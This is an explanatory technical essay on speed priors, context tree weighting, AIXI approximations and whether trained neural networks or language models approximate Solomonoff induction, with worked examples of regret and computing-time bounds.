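*The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) defines the prior by a random procedure. A machine starts with an allowance of one step. Whenever it has used more than its allowance, it flips a coin, doubling the allowance on heads and halting on tails. When the program needs another bit, the machine flips a coin to choose it and halves the allowance. The probability that the output begins with x is S_Fast(x), up to a constant factor. Each extra bit lowers this probability twice, because the flip must produce the right bit and the machine then needs another heads to restore its allowance.

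Filan and colleagues introduced a variant that counts length only once:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \text{ outputs } x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

where t(p,x) is the number of steps that p takes to output x.

The two programs from the discussion of Levin search show the difference. Program A is 10 bits long, takes 16 steps and outputs 1 next. Program B is 8 bits long, takes 1,000 steps and outputs 0.

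| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of a 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | $9.8 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{-3}$ | 0.20 |
| S_Fast | $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.80 |
| S_Kt | $6.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.94 |

The slow 5-bit program would outweigh A and B together under M. But it takes $2^{25}$ steps, so its weight is 1/2,048 of A's under S_Fast and 1/65,536 of A's under S_Kt.

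Despite its name, S_Fast favours short, slow programs over longer, faster ones more than S_Kt does. Adding one bit to a program's length lowers its weight as much as quadrupling its running time under S_Fast, but only as much as doubling it under S_Kt. Suppose that a 10-bit program takes $2^{20}$ steps and a 16-bit program takes $2^{10}$. The shorter program has 64 times the weight of the faster one under M and 4 times under S_Fast, but the faster one has 16 times the weight of the shorter under S_Kt.

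### How much prior weight slow data have

The total S_Kt weight of all data that no program can output within t steps is at most 1/t. To avoid counting the same data twice, let $C_t$ be the set of strings that take every program more than t steps, although some program can output each of their shorter beginnings within t steps. Every slow string begins with exactly one member of $C_t$, so it is enough to add up the weights of the programs that output one of these members. Let Q be the set of those programs, and let $t_p$ be the number of steps that p takes to do so. Their total weight is

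$$\sum_{p \in Q} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t_p} \;\le\; \frac{1}{t} \sum_{p \in Q} 2^{-|p|} \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}.$$

The first inequality holds because every running time in the sum exceeds t. The second is the Kraft inequality, which applies because no program in the sum is the beginning of another.

Before any data arrive, a reasoner who believes S_Kt therefore gives a probability of at most one in a million to data that take more than a million steps to compute. Stopping every run after a million steps could still change the forecast noticeably. The same proof limits the weight of the slow programs for any particular string x to 1/t, but the programs already found may have far less weight than that. A 20-bit program that reproduces the data in 1,000 steps has a weight of about $10^{-9}$, so the slow programs could outweigh it a thousandfold. To guarantee that they have at most about 1% of this program's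 weight, the reasoner would have to run the others for about 100 billion steps each.

The bound of 1/t also applies only to the prior, and doesn't limit how often slow processes generate data in the world. If a slow process does generate the data, the reasoner still suffers the losses that follow when the true program drops out, even though the prior gave that program little weight.

Filan and colleagues prove that much slower programs lose influence as data accumulate, but this can take a lot of data. If a 20-bit program writes n bits in n steps, all programs that take at least n² steps together have at most $2^{20}/n$ times its weight. That bound falls below 1% only after about 100 million bits.

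### What the penalty adds to the loss

A reasoner that uses S_Kt keeps a regret bound against every program, however slow. If p* generates the data and needs t steps for the first n bits, it contributes $2^{-|p^*|}/t$ to the sum, so

$$\text{total log loss} \le |p^*| \ln 2 + \ln t.$$

In the earlier example, a 20-bit program needed n² steps to write n bits, so a cap of a million steps cut it off after bit 1,000. If the remaining programs did no better than a fair coin, the total loss by bit 10,000 was about 6,250. Under S_Kt, the total loss is at most 32.3 by bit 10,000 and at most 41.5 by bit one million. The reasoner needs more computing time to achieve this smaller loss, because it has to keep running the program past the million-step cap.

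The bound for S_Fast is 2|p*| ln 2 + ln t, which is 46.1 after 10,000 bits. A reasoner that always predicts the more probable bit adds at least ln 2 to its log loss with every mistake, so over a million bits it makes at most 59 mistakes with S_Kt and 79 with S_Fast, compared with 20 under M. If the running time is polynomial in n, ln t grows like log n, and so does the maximum number of mistakes. But if p* needs $2^n$ steps for n bits, ln t is n ln 2, which is the loss from treating every bit as a coin flip, so the bound no longer guarantees better predictions than guessing.

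The extra term ln t can be interpreted as the total loss from wrongly expecting the data to end. As a program writes more bits, t(p,x) rises and the program's weight falls, even if every prediction was right, as though it had given some probability to the data ending at each point. For the program that needs n² steps, this probability is 1 − (1,000/1,001)², or about 0.2%, after bit 1,000. A step limit puts the expected end at a single point, whereas S_Kt spreads it over all later times. Normalising the forecasts removes most of the loss when a single program holds nearly all the weight.

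### Learning from random data

S_Kt also has a guarantee for data with a random element. Filan and colleagues consider a true distribution μ that a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the estimates form a semimeasure and never fall below some fixed fraction of the true probability. They prove that the relative entropy $D_n$ between μ and S_Kt is then of order log n. $D_n$ is S_Kt's expected total log loss over n bits, minus the expected loss of a reasoner who knows μ.

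The proof converts probabilities into programs. Suppose a source produces ones with probability 0.7. A decoder divides the line from 0 to 1 into one interval for each possible string, whose length is the string's probability, so the string 11 gets an interval of length 0.49. The program's input bits specify a point on the line more and more precisely, and the decoder writes a string once the point must lie inside that string's interval. Every interval contains a binary interval (one that a finite input specifies exactly) at least a quarter as long. A string x with probability μ(x) therefore has a program whose weight $2^{-|p|}$ is at least μ(x)/4.

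The decoder takes polynomial time, so dividing by the running time costs only a polynomial factor. Simulating the decoder on the universal machine adds a constant number of bits and another polynomial slowdown. For some constant c > 0, this gives

$$S_{Kt}(x) \ge \frac{c\,\mu(x)}{\text{polynomial in } n},$$

apart from strings so improbable that reading their programs takes longer, which the full proof also covers. Taking logarithms turns the polynomial into a term of order log n.

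The bound extends to any loss between 0 and 1 per forecast. If a reasoner who knows μ has an expected total loss of $L_n$, the S_Kt reasoner loses at most

$$2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_n D_n}$$

more. Suppose that the source above runs for 10,000 bits and that $D_n$ is 20. Always predicting a 1 gives 3,000 errors on average, and the bound allows S_Kt up to 530 more. For long sequences, the extra loss per bit tends to zero. The size of $D_n$ depends on a constant that differs from one source to another, so the theorem doesn't tell a reasoner how many bits it needs for a particular forecast.

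### Why counting length twice causes trouble

The same proof fails for S_Fast because a program for random data must contain nearly all the randomness. A typical string of 1,000 bits from the 0.7 source has probability of about $2^{-881}$ and contains about 881 bits of information, so its program has at least roughly 881 bits. Under S_Kt, the program's length multiplies its weight by about $2^{-881}$, which matches the probability of the data. Under S_Fast, the factor is about $2^{-1762}$, the square of that probability. The proof therefore allows an extra loss as large as the information in the data, which grows in proportion to n for most random sources.

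A better estimate of the sum can't save this proof, as a short calculation shows. Each program contributes at most $2 \times 2^{-|p|} \times 2^{-|p|}$ to S_Fast(x). No single $2^{-|p|}$ exceeds M(x), and together they add up to M(x), so

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \le 2\,M(x)^2.$$

The expected log loss of S_Fast is therefore at least twice that of M, minus ln 2. M's expected loss is at least that of a reasoner who knows the true probabilities, which is about 611 on these 1,000 bits. So S_Fast has an expected loss of at least 1,221, while a reasoner who gave every bit a probability of one half would have a loss of 693.

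Most of this loss comes from normalising forecasts for 0 and 1 that sum to much less than 1. Suppose the true probabilities of a 1 and a 0 are 0.7 and 0.3, and each forecast is roughly the square of the true probability. The forecasts are then 0.49 and 0.09, and normalising them gives about 0.84 and 0.16. The reasoner correctly considers a 1 more likely but is too confident, and loses about 66 more than necessary over 1,000 bits. It would also keep accepting bets that are profitable only if the probability of a 1 is above 80%. This calculation is rough because it assumes that running times affect both continuations equally.

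Filan and colleagues suspected that S_Fast has no general guarantee for random data, but left the question open. The calculation supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it, and no proof either way seems to have appeared since.

### The computing time each prior takes

Under S_Fast, the phases after phase k have a total weight of at most $2^{-k}$, so a reasoner can stop once this bound is a small fraction of the weight it has found for the data. By running more phases, it can make the interval that must contain the forecast as narrow as it likes, which no method could guarantee for M.

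The time this takes depends on how easy the data are to compute. For any n bits, a program can contain the data and print them, so S_Fast(x) is at least about $2^{-2n}$, apart from a polynomial factor. The reasoner may therefore need about 2n phases, which take time exponential in n. Far fewer phases are enough if a short, fast program generates the data. For example, if a 10-bit program writes 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps and the reasoner wants the remaining weight to be below 1% of that program's, it needs 37 phases, or about ten trillion steps. With a 20-bit program, the total time is more than a million times as large, but for any given program the total grows only polynomially with n.

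Estimating the tiny probability of an unexpected bit to within 1% takes longer, but Filan and colleagues show that it still takes polynomial time on such sequences, because a program can run the true program for n bits and then print the unexpected bit. Stating n takes about 2 log₂ n bits, which S_Fast counts twice, so this program's weight falls by a factor of n⁴.

S_Kt takes much longer to calculate, because long programs have more weight. After phase k, the remaining programs have a total weight of at most 2/(k + 1). Filan and colleagues' proof of this considers only programs that are longer than k bits or take more than $2^k$ steps. It misses some remaining programs, such as a 25-bit program that takes $2^{20}$ steps when k is 40, but a small change repairs it. A remaining program with more than k/2 bits takes at least (k + 1)/2 steps to read its own bits, and one with at most k/2 bits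 must take more than $2^{k/2}$ steps, which is also at least (k + 1)/2. A program's weight is $2^{-\text{length}}$ divided by its number of steps, so each remaining program has a weight of at most $2^{-\text{length}}$ times 2/(k + 1). The total is at most 2/(k + 1) because, by the Kraft inequality, the $2^{-\text{length}}$ terms sum to at most 1.

After 40 phases, the remainder is at most about $10^{-12}$ under S_Fast, but the bound for S_Kt is still about 0.05. In the example with the 10-bit program, bringing the S_Kt bound below 1% of that program's weight would take about 200 million phases, and the final phase would run for more than $2^{200{,}000{,}000}$ steps.

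| | S_Kt | S_Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Data with a proven loss bound | From any source that a program can estimate in polynomial time | From deterministic programs that run in polynomial time |
| Extra log loss after n bits | Order log n | Order log n |
| Computing time for any data | Doubly exponential | Exponential |
| Computing time on polynomial-time sequences | Exponential | Polynomial |

These times are upper limits. Filan and colleagues prove that neither prior can be computed in polynomial time for all data, but they don't know how far a better method could reduce the times.

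The extra factor of $2^{-|p|}$ makes S_Fast easier to compute but weakens its guarantee. Padding a program with j extra bits that it reads and ignores gives $2^j$ copies. Under S_Kt, as under M, the number of copies makes up for their extra length. Their total weight under S_Kt falls only because they must specify j and spend time reading the padding. Under S_Fast, each copy has its weight divided by $4^j$, so their total weight halves with every extra bit and the reasoner can soon ignore them. But S_Fast reduces the weight of random data just as quickly, because random data also need long programs.

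Quantum computers may help with part of the problem. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives two quantum algorithms for the speed prior. One has a quadratic speed-up, which would reduce $2^{40}$ steps to about $2^{20}$. The other has an exponential speed-up but gives a cruder approximation. Both estimate probabilities that are often so small that the error may exceed the result unless the computer runs a very large number of trials.

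*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) assumes that some algorithm can efficiently estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string within a given time. Under this assumption, which may not hold, a reasoner can predict sequences efficiently without calculating a speed prior.

### Do fast hypotheses deserve more belief?

Solomonoff assumed only that a computable distribution generates the data, which allows for real randomness. Schmidhuber assumes that a deterministic program generates everything we observe. Some machine must run that program, and he finds it plausible that the machine has limited resources. Data that take a long time to compute should therefore be rare. He postulates that the total prior probability of all data that no method can compute within t steps is at most inversely proportional to t.

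In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, he argues from everyday experience that most of the data on a personal computer took microseconds to compute, some took seconds, a few files took hours, and very few took days.

Schmidhuber also argues that the reasoner doesn't have to know how the world's machine works. If that machine is inefficient, or differs from the reasoner's own, the data come from a distribution other than the speed prior. The speed prior still gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that this distribution gives it. By the usual regret bound, the reasoner then loses at most a constant more than if it had known the distribution. This protects well against choosing the wrong machine, but it depends on the real process also favouring fast programs.

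The everyday argument is weak because people choose which programs to run and usually prefer ones that finish while they wait. So the distribution of running times on a personal computer may reflect their patience more than any fact about the world.

The postulate also doesn't determine the size of the penalty. Both speed priors satisfy it, up to a constant factor, and so does a prior that divides each program's weight by t². For programs A and B, the probability of a 1 under these three priors is 0.80, 0.94 and 0.999 respectively. Limited resources might only mean that the machine can't run anything beyond some enormous number of steps. Such a limit would give no reason to prefer a program that takes 16 steps to one that takes 1,000.

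Nothing observed so far requires a preference for fast programs. Schmidhuber says that no physical evidence contradicts a universe computed by a deterministic program, but this lack of evidence is also compatible with Solomonoff's weaker assumption. Schmidhuber does derive some unusual predictions, including that seemingly random events, such as the decay of a neutron, follow a fast pseudo-random generator (a short program whose output looks random). He acknowledges that physicists might confirm this by finding the generator, but may not be able to refute it within any fixed time.

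Another prediction is that the probability of the universe lasting $2^n$ times longer than it already has is at most about $2^{-n}$. This follows almost directly from dividing by t, which already builds in an expectation that the data will end, so it adds no independent support for the postulate. The prediction that large-scale quantum computing won't work well is easier to test. If the quantum algorithms for computing the speed prior ever ran successfully on a large scale, that would be evidence against Schmidhuber's reason for believing in that prior.

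A more modest defence is that the penalty describes only what a reasoner has time to compute. Catt and Hutter treat the speed prior this way, as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior. This defence requires no assumptions about physics and seems easier to accept, but it leads to a different forecast once a slow program has finished. If the reasoner has already run both A and B, it has no practical reason to reduce B's weight for the 1,000 steps that B took. It should return to the weights under M, which make the probability of a 1 equal to 0.2 instead of 0.8.

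The penalty then affects only which programs the reasoner runs, and the reasoner no longer knows when it can safely stop. The remaining weight is at most $2^{-k}$ under S_Fast, but this limit does not apply under M, so a single slow program could still reverse the forecast.

If the penalty represents the computation a reasoner has to do, total running time is also the wrong thing to penalise when the reasoner stores each program's state, because it then runs only the additional steps for each new bit.

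## Can many hypotheses share one computation?

The constraint N × T ≤ B applies when every hypothesis needs a separate run. If hypotheses have work in common, a reasoner can do that work once, so testing more hypotheses doesn't always leave less time for each. Simple statistical models can share nearly all of their work, while arbitrary programs share only the steps before they first differ. A neural network can also learn to imitate the combined forecast of many programs, so the reasoner doesn't have to run them when making a forecast.

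### Averaging 458,330 models with six updates

In some data sources, the probability of the next bit depends only on the last few bits. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) gives an example with three cases. After a 1, the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.1. After a 0, that probability is 0.3 if the bit before the 0 was a 1, and 0.5 if it was also a 0. These cases form a tree that branches on the last bit and, after a 0, on the one before it. A reasoner has to learn the shape of the tree and the probability at each of its ends, or leaves.

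The number of possible tree shapes grows quickly with the depth D, the largest number of past bits that a tree may use. A tree either ignores the past or branches on the last bit, and each of the two branches can carry any tree of depth up to D − 1. So if there are N trees for one depth, there are N² + 1 for the next. For depths 0 to 5, this gives 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 trees.

Context tree weighting averages the forecasts of all these trees without listing them. For each context s, which is a string of recent bits, it counts how many zeros ($a_s$) and ones ($b_s$) have followed s so far. When s comes up again, a rule called the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator gives a 1 the probability $(b_s + \tfrac12)/(a_s + b_s + 1)$. Let $P_e(s)$ be the product of the probabilities that this rule gave to all the bits that followed s. Each context shorter than D bits then has the weighted probability

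$$P_w(s) = \tfrac12\,P_e(s) + \tfrac12\,P_w(0s)\,P_w(1s),$$

where 0s and 1s extend the context one bit further into the past. For contexts of D bits, which have no extensions, $P_w$ equals $P_e$. The value for the empty context is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence.

The first term covers the trees that stop at s, and the second covers those that branch there. At the top of a tree of depth 5, $P_w(0)$ and $P_w(1)$ are each a weighted sum over 677 trees, so multiplying them once covers all 677² = 458,329 pairs of trees. The first term adds the tree that never branches. Each decision to branch or stop halves a tree's weight, so the example tree, with two branchings and three leaves, has weight $2^{-5}$.

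Suppose that D is 1, the bit before the data was a 0, and the data are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. A 1 has followed a 0 four times, and a 0 has followed a 1 four times. The rule assigns the bits in each context a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8, or 0.273. The tree that uses the last bit multiplies the probabilities for the two contexts, so it assigns the data a probability of 0.0748. The tree that ignores the last bit assigns them only 0.0011. The two trees began with equal weight, so the tree that uses the last bit now has 98.6% of the total. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to a 1 coming next, and the other tree assigns 0.5, so the combined forecast is 0.89.

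Each new bit affects only the contexts that match the most recent bits, from the empty context up to the context of D bits. At depth 5, the reasoner therefore updates six values per bit. Running all 458,330 trees separately would take at least one update per tree for each bit, or about 76,000 times as many updates. *Context Tree Switching* (2011) gives the total time for n bits as order nD.

The regret bound starts from the usual argument that a sum is at least as large as any of its terms. The reasoner also has to learn the probability at each leaf, which adds at most ½ log₂ m + 1 bits of loss for a leaf that comes up m times. For a tree with k leaves and weight $2^{-\Gamma}$, Willems and colleagues combine these into a bound that, for n of at least k, amounts to

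$$\text{regret} \le \left(\Gamma + \frac{k}{2}\log_2\frac{n}{k} + k\right)\ln 2.$$

They allow two more bits for turning the forecasts into a compressed file, which a predictor doesn't need. For the example tree, the regret is at most 14.3 after 1,000 bits and 24.6 after a million. The bound holds for every sequence, even one that no tree generated. It also matches a lower bound that Jorma Rissanen proved in 1984, so no other method can do substantially better on these sources.

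The hypotheses that can share this computation form a narrow class. Suppose the data repeat ten zeros and a 1 forever. A tree of depth 5 uses only the last five bits, so its prediction is the same after five zeros as after ten. The best it can do is to give a 1 a probability of 1/6 whenever the last five bits are zeros. Its loss is then at least 2.7 for each repetition, or about 2,700 after 11,000 bits, whereas the loss under Solomonoff's prior never exceeds 13.9 if a 20-bit program generates the data. Depth 10 is enough for this sequence, but no depth is enough for a program that writes 1, 01, 001, 0001 and so on, because the runs of zeros eventually become longer than any context.

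*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) shows a similar limit in an experiment. Context tree weighting predicted the next bit much better than a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. But it was no better than the transformer at extrapolating beyond the range of the training data or at recovering the exact rule that generated that data.

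### An agent built on context trees

Joel Veness and colleagues approximated AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009). Their agent predicts with a version of context tree weighting that allows for the agent's actions. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the more promising actions instead of working through every future.

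An agent that plans by simulating 1,000 futures of 100 bits each needs 100,000 forecasts before each action. With trees up to depth 5, this takes about 600,000 updates using context tree weighting, but about 46 billion if the agent runs every tree separately.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) presents this design as the first demonstration that AIXI's theory can lead to a practical agent, and claims that the design largely preserves AIXI's generality. That claim seems fair for the planning method, which doesn't depend on a particular task, but too strong for learning, because AIXI considers every program while the approximation considers only trees of limited depth.

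### Programs with the same beginning

Arbitrary programs can also share computation, although they don't split into independent branches as the trees do. Two programs that start with the same bits run identically until the machine reads a bit on which they differ. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes a search that uses this fact. The search starts with one run that has read no program bits. Whenever a run needs another bit, the search makes two copies of it, gives one a 0 and the other a 1, and divides the run's share of time equally between them. Whenever a run that has read $n$ bits writes another bit of output, the search adds $2^{-n}$ to the estimated weight of the string the run has written so far.

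A run that has read n bits gets $2^{-n}$ of the time, which is Levin allocation without a prepared list of programs. The same method can compute the forecasts of a single program that makes random choices, by forking at each random bit instead of at each program bit.

The saving depends on when a program reads its bits. Suppose a program takes $s_k$ steps between reading bit k and reading the next one. During those steps it has $2^{-k}$ of the time, so the search as a whole takes $2^k s_k$ steps. A program of L bits therefore finishes after

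$$\sum_{k=0}^{L} 2^k s_k \text{ steps, instead of } 2^L \sum_{k=0}^{L} s_k \text{ with a separate run.}$$

A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps would finish after about 1,049 million total steps if it ran separately with a $2^{-20}$ share of them. The table shows the results with forking, assuming that reading and copying take no time.

| When the program reads its 20 bits | Steps until it finishes | Saving |
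|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 1,049 million | None |
| One every 50 steps | 105 million | 10 times |
| Ten at the start, ten after 990 steps | 11.5 million | 91 times |

Each extra bit of program length doubles the work, so a tenfold saving lets the reasoner search programs about three bits longer. A 91-fold saving adds only six or seven bits. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the time needed to match a given program still grows exponentially with its length.

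Forking saves more when a program never reads some of its bits. In a list of all 20-bit strings, a 10-bit program appears 1,024 times with different padding. The forking search runs it only once, because the machine never reads the padding. If a run writes a wrong bit after reading five program bits, the reasoner can also discard all 32,768 of the 20-bit programs that begin with those bits.

This saving disappears if the language's interpreter loads the whole program before executing it, because all the forks then happen before any useful work. Copying a run also takes time and memory, especially if the run has already filled a long tape. A run that gets stuck keeps its share of time. If it has read only three bits, it takes an eighth of all later computation unless the reasoner can prove that it will never write again.

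### Doing the search in advance

A reasoner that expects to make many forecasts can do most of the search before any data arrive. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on the outputs of random programs, with limits on the programs' length and running time. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) explains why this should produce a Bayesian predictor. Each training sequence comes from a source drawn from a prior, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its log loss on that sequence. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network adapts to new data only by taking them as input.

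Suppose that the prior gives source ν the weight $w_\nu$, so that the mixture is $\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu$. If ρ denotes the network's forecasts, its average log loss in training is

$$H(\xi) + D(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

The entropy H(ξ) doesn't depend on the network. The relative entropy D(ξ‖ρ) is never negative and is zero only when ρ and ξ give the same probabilities. A network that reached the lowest possible loss would therefore make the same forecasts as a weighted vote among all the sources, without running any of them. The time it took per forecast wouldn't depend on how many programs had contributed to its training.

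Training requires running a huge number of programs. Because these programs run under limits, the training target is a truncated prior, and even perfect training leaves out slow programs. Raising the limits brings the target closer to Solomonoff's prior but makes training slower.

Li and Teng describe the performance of networks trained this way as strong. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data can't fully explain this, because a network could fit every training sequence and still predict anything on a new one. The network's design must also favour some ways of extending the data over others, and it is not yet clear how closely that bias matches a preference for short programs.

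Training also covers programs unevenly. A particular 20-bit program comes up about once in a million draws, so poor predictions of its output barely raise the average loss.

### How much harm a small error can do

Li and Teng ask what happens if a network gets close to the ideal mixture without reaching it. Their theorem assumes that the true source μ belongs to a countable class in which every source has a positive weight, and that D(ξ‖ρ) is at most η bits over the whole infinite sequence. Let S be the total expected squared error of the network's forecasts, compared with the true probabilities, when μ generates the data. Then

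$$S \le \frac{e \ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu} + \frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

The factor in front is about 1.1. The first term is the familiar bound for an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and the second comes from imperfect training. In the universal case, the class contains every source that a program can generate from coin flips without ever stopping. If the shortest program for μ has K bits, its weight is proportional to $2^{-K}$, and the bound becomes a constant times

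$$K + \eta\,2^{K}.$$

An imperfect predictor's total error is therefore finite, but the bound on it grows exponentially with the complexity of the true source. For infinitely many sources, some predictor with an average error of at most η has a total error within a constant factor of this bound, so a better proof could not remove the exponential term.

The proof makes a good predictor's forecasts worse only where this hardly changes the average. Suppose a source of about 20 bits always writes the same sequence, and the mixture gives its opening bits a probability of $2^{-20}$. After this opening, we replace the next N forecasts along the sequence with fair coin flips. Each replacement adds at most one bit of relative entropy, and only if the opening occurs, so all N add at most $N \times 2^{-20}$ bits. With η = 0.01, N can be 10,485. If this source generates the data, each of those forecasts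 gives the right bit a probability of one half, for a squared error of $(1/2)^2 + (1/2)^2 = 1/2$. The total is about 5,242, compared with at most 13.9 for the ideal mixture.

This failure barely affects the average score, because the source is so rare. Li and Teng prove that imperfect training adds at most η ln 2 to the expected total error if the prior also determines which sources occur in use. With η = 0.01, that is about 0.007. A predictor can therefore have a good average score and still make useless forecasts on a rare source.

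The lower bound shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training tends to produce one. The spoiled predictor also differs for each source, so no single predictor has to fail on all of them. The bounds don't determine how small η is for a real network, which depends on the network's size and training. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, then checked and revised them, but the construction above is simple enough to check by hand.

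The theorem also suggests a remedy. If a family of sources has a total weight of W, the average error within it is bounded by that of an ideal predictor for the family plus a term of order

$$\log\frac{1}{W} + \frac{\eta}{W}.$$

Suppose a family has a millionth of the prior weight. Drawing 10% of the training sequences from it reduces the factor multiplying η from a million to ten, if training reaches the same η. The guarantee for everything else becomes somewhat weaker. The reasoner must also know in advance which rare sources will matter, and a universal prior was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

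The choice of universal machine matters here too. If translating between two machines changes program lengths by at most c bits, training a network with one machine's prior and testing it with the other's may multiply its η by up to $4^c$, which is about a million for c = 10. An ideal mixture's extra loss would only be proportional to c, so an unsuitable machine does much more harm when training is imperfect.

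With a finite number of training sequences, the relative entropy may be infinite, because the network may give zero probability to something that never appeared in training. Li and Teng show that the expected excess squared error is still at most the error from the network's limited design and optimisation, plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. Their result covers only sequences as long as those in training. Whether such networks keep predicting well on longer sequences is an open problem, and a serious one because the method is supposed to predict indefinitely.

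### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Large language models also learn by reducing log loss on the next symbol, but from human text instead of the outputs of random programs. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that such training approximates Solomonoff's prior. A trained model can compress a text, because a symbol it predicts well needs only a short code. The compressed text, together with instructions for decoding it, is a program that outputs the original text. Wan and Mei add up the weights of all programs of this form and show that the total is at most the text's weight under Solomonoff's prior. Better training shortens the codes, which raises the total.

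This establishes a lower bound but doesn't show that the bound is close. The programs that decode a model's code are only some of those that output the text, and the others may predict a different continuation. Wan and Mei's result about forecasts assumes that the two weights are approximately equal, which is the point in dispute. They also treat the model's parameters as part of the universal machine, so billions of bits don't count towards program length. In their experiments, models, especially small ones, classified texts better when given examples on which they had been less confident. Many other theories of learning would also predict this.

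Zenil and colleagues argue the opposite. Minimising log loss makes a model match the distribution of its training data, but that objective doesn't list programs or weight them by $2^{-L}$. They accept that a network might still learn to do something similar, and they tested whether 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, do so. The models had to predict digits in sequences from a known class of 177,591 programs.

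A mixture that gives a tenth of its weight to the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator can never fall more than log₂ 10 (about 3.32) bits behind it. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the estimator, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst 128 bits. The models also gave some probability to continuations that no program in the class produces.

This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary training reliably produces a predictor with Solomonoff's guarantees, but it doesn't rule out every approximation. Over 256 symbols, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind the estimator. Solomonoff's prior would allow the same gap if the estimator's program were 7 to 13 bits long, so the threshold of 3.32 bits is stricter than the theory requires. Some of the other models kept falling further behind, which is harder to reconcile with bounded regret. Zenil and colleagues consider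 newer systems that combine language models with explicit symbolic computation better candidates, though still limited.

Ebtekar and colleagues are more sympathetic to the idea that modern AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. They cite a proof that random settings of a wide network's parameters disproportionately produce functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Narrow networks resemble short programs, but Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the same bias holds for short programs in general. By Li and Teng's theorem, a model can be close to an ideal mixture on average and still fail badly on sequences that were rare in its training. Neither good results on ordinary text nor bad results on artificial digits are therefore enough on their own to show whether a model approximates Solomonoff induction.

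## How close to ideal induction can a time-limited predictor come?

Solomonoff's prior M learns every sequence that a program can generate, but no fast predictor can learn even every sequence that a fast program can generate. A fast program can use the predictor's own forecasts to generate a sequence that the predictor never learns. Weaker guarantees are possible if the predictor has more time than the programs it is compared with.

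### A sequence built against its predictor

A predictor runs in polynomial time if the time for its n-th forecast is at most some fixed power of n. The following program uses such a predictor to generate a sequence.

1. Run the predictor on the bits written so far.
2. If it gives 0 at least as much probability as 1, write a 1. Otherwise, write a 0.
3. Return to the first step.

The predictor gives every bit of this sequence a probability of at most one half, so its log loss grows by at least ln 2 per bit. Yet a program only slightly longer than the predictor's own code can generate the sequence, and if the n-th forecast takes n² steps, the program produces the first n bits in about n³/3 steps. The predictor's regret against this program grows in proportion to n, so no predictor can both run in polynomial time and learn all polynomial-time sequences.

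The sequence can be very simple. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, which forecasts from the number of zeros and ones so far, starts by giving a 1 probability 1/2, so the program writes a 1. The probability of a 1 then rises to 3/4, so the program writes a 0. The counts are equal again, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. A context tree that uses the last bit learns this sequence quickly, but the same construction produces a different sequence that the context tree predicts badly.

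Putnam's argument against computable predictors works the same way. Counting the steps also shows that the program needs hardly more time per bit than the predictor needs per forecast. The argument doesn't depend on how the predictor works, so it also applies to a neural network trained in advance to make forecasts.

Filan and colleagues use this construction to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either speed prior to within a fixed relative error. For example, suppose an algorithm could approximate S_Kt to within 10% in polynomial time, and the program built against it has 1,000 bits and takes n³ steps to output n bits. S_Kt's total log loss on the first n bits is then at most 1,000 ln 2 + 3 ln n. A 10% error can make the wrong bit look at least as likely as the right one only if S_Kt gave the right bit a probability of at most 0.55, so each mistake adds at least 0.598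 to this loss. The approximation can therefore make at most 1,195 mistakes in the first 1,300 bits, but it gets all 1,300 wrong.

S_Fast does take polynomial time on each polynomial-time sequence. This is consistent with the theorem because no single power of n is enough for all of them.

### Giving the predictor more time than its competitors

A reasoner can avoid the problem by choosing in advance which programs to compete with. Suppose it considers only programs of up to 20 bits that need at most 1,000 steps for each new forecast. There are about 2.1 million of them, so a reasoner that stores their states can run them all in about 2.1 billion steps per bit. If it gives them equal weight, its regret against each is at most 21 ln 2, about 14.6.

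The usual way to generate a sequence built against this predictor is to run the predictor, which takes more than two billion steps per bit, too many for any of the competing programs. They can't predict the sequence well by any other method either, because the predictor's loss on n bits is at least n ln 2 and exceeds each competitor's loss by at most 14.6. Every competitor therefore loses at least n ln 2 − 14.6, almost as much as it would by assigning probability 1/2 to each bit.

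This predictor never learns a source that needs a 21-bit program. In 1989 Vladimir Vovk found a polynomial-time predictor for a class of sources whose descriptions can grow with the data. As Filan and colleagues explain, the class depends on two functions, α and γ. A source belongs to it if a machine can calculate the probability of any n-bit string within γ(n) steps, reading at most α(n) bits of the source's program. The program may be infinitely long. For example, the probability of a 1 in round n might be some unknown number rounded to log₂ n binary digits.

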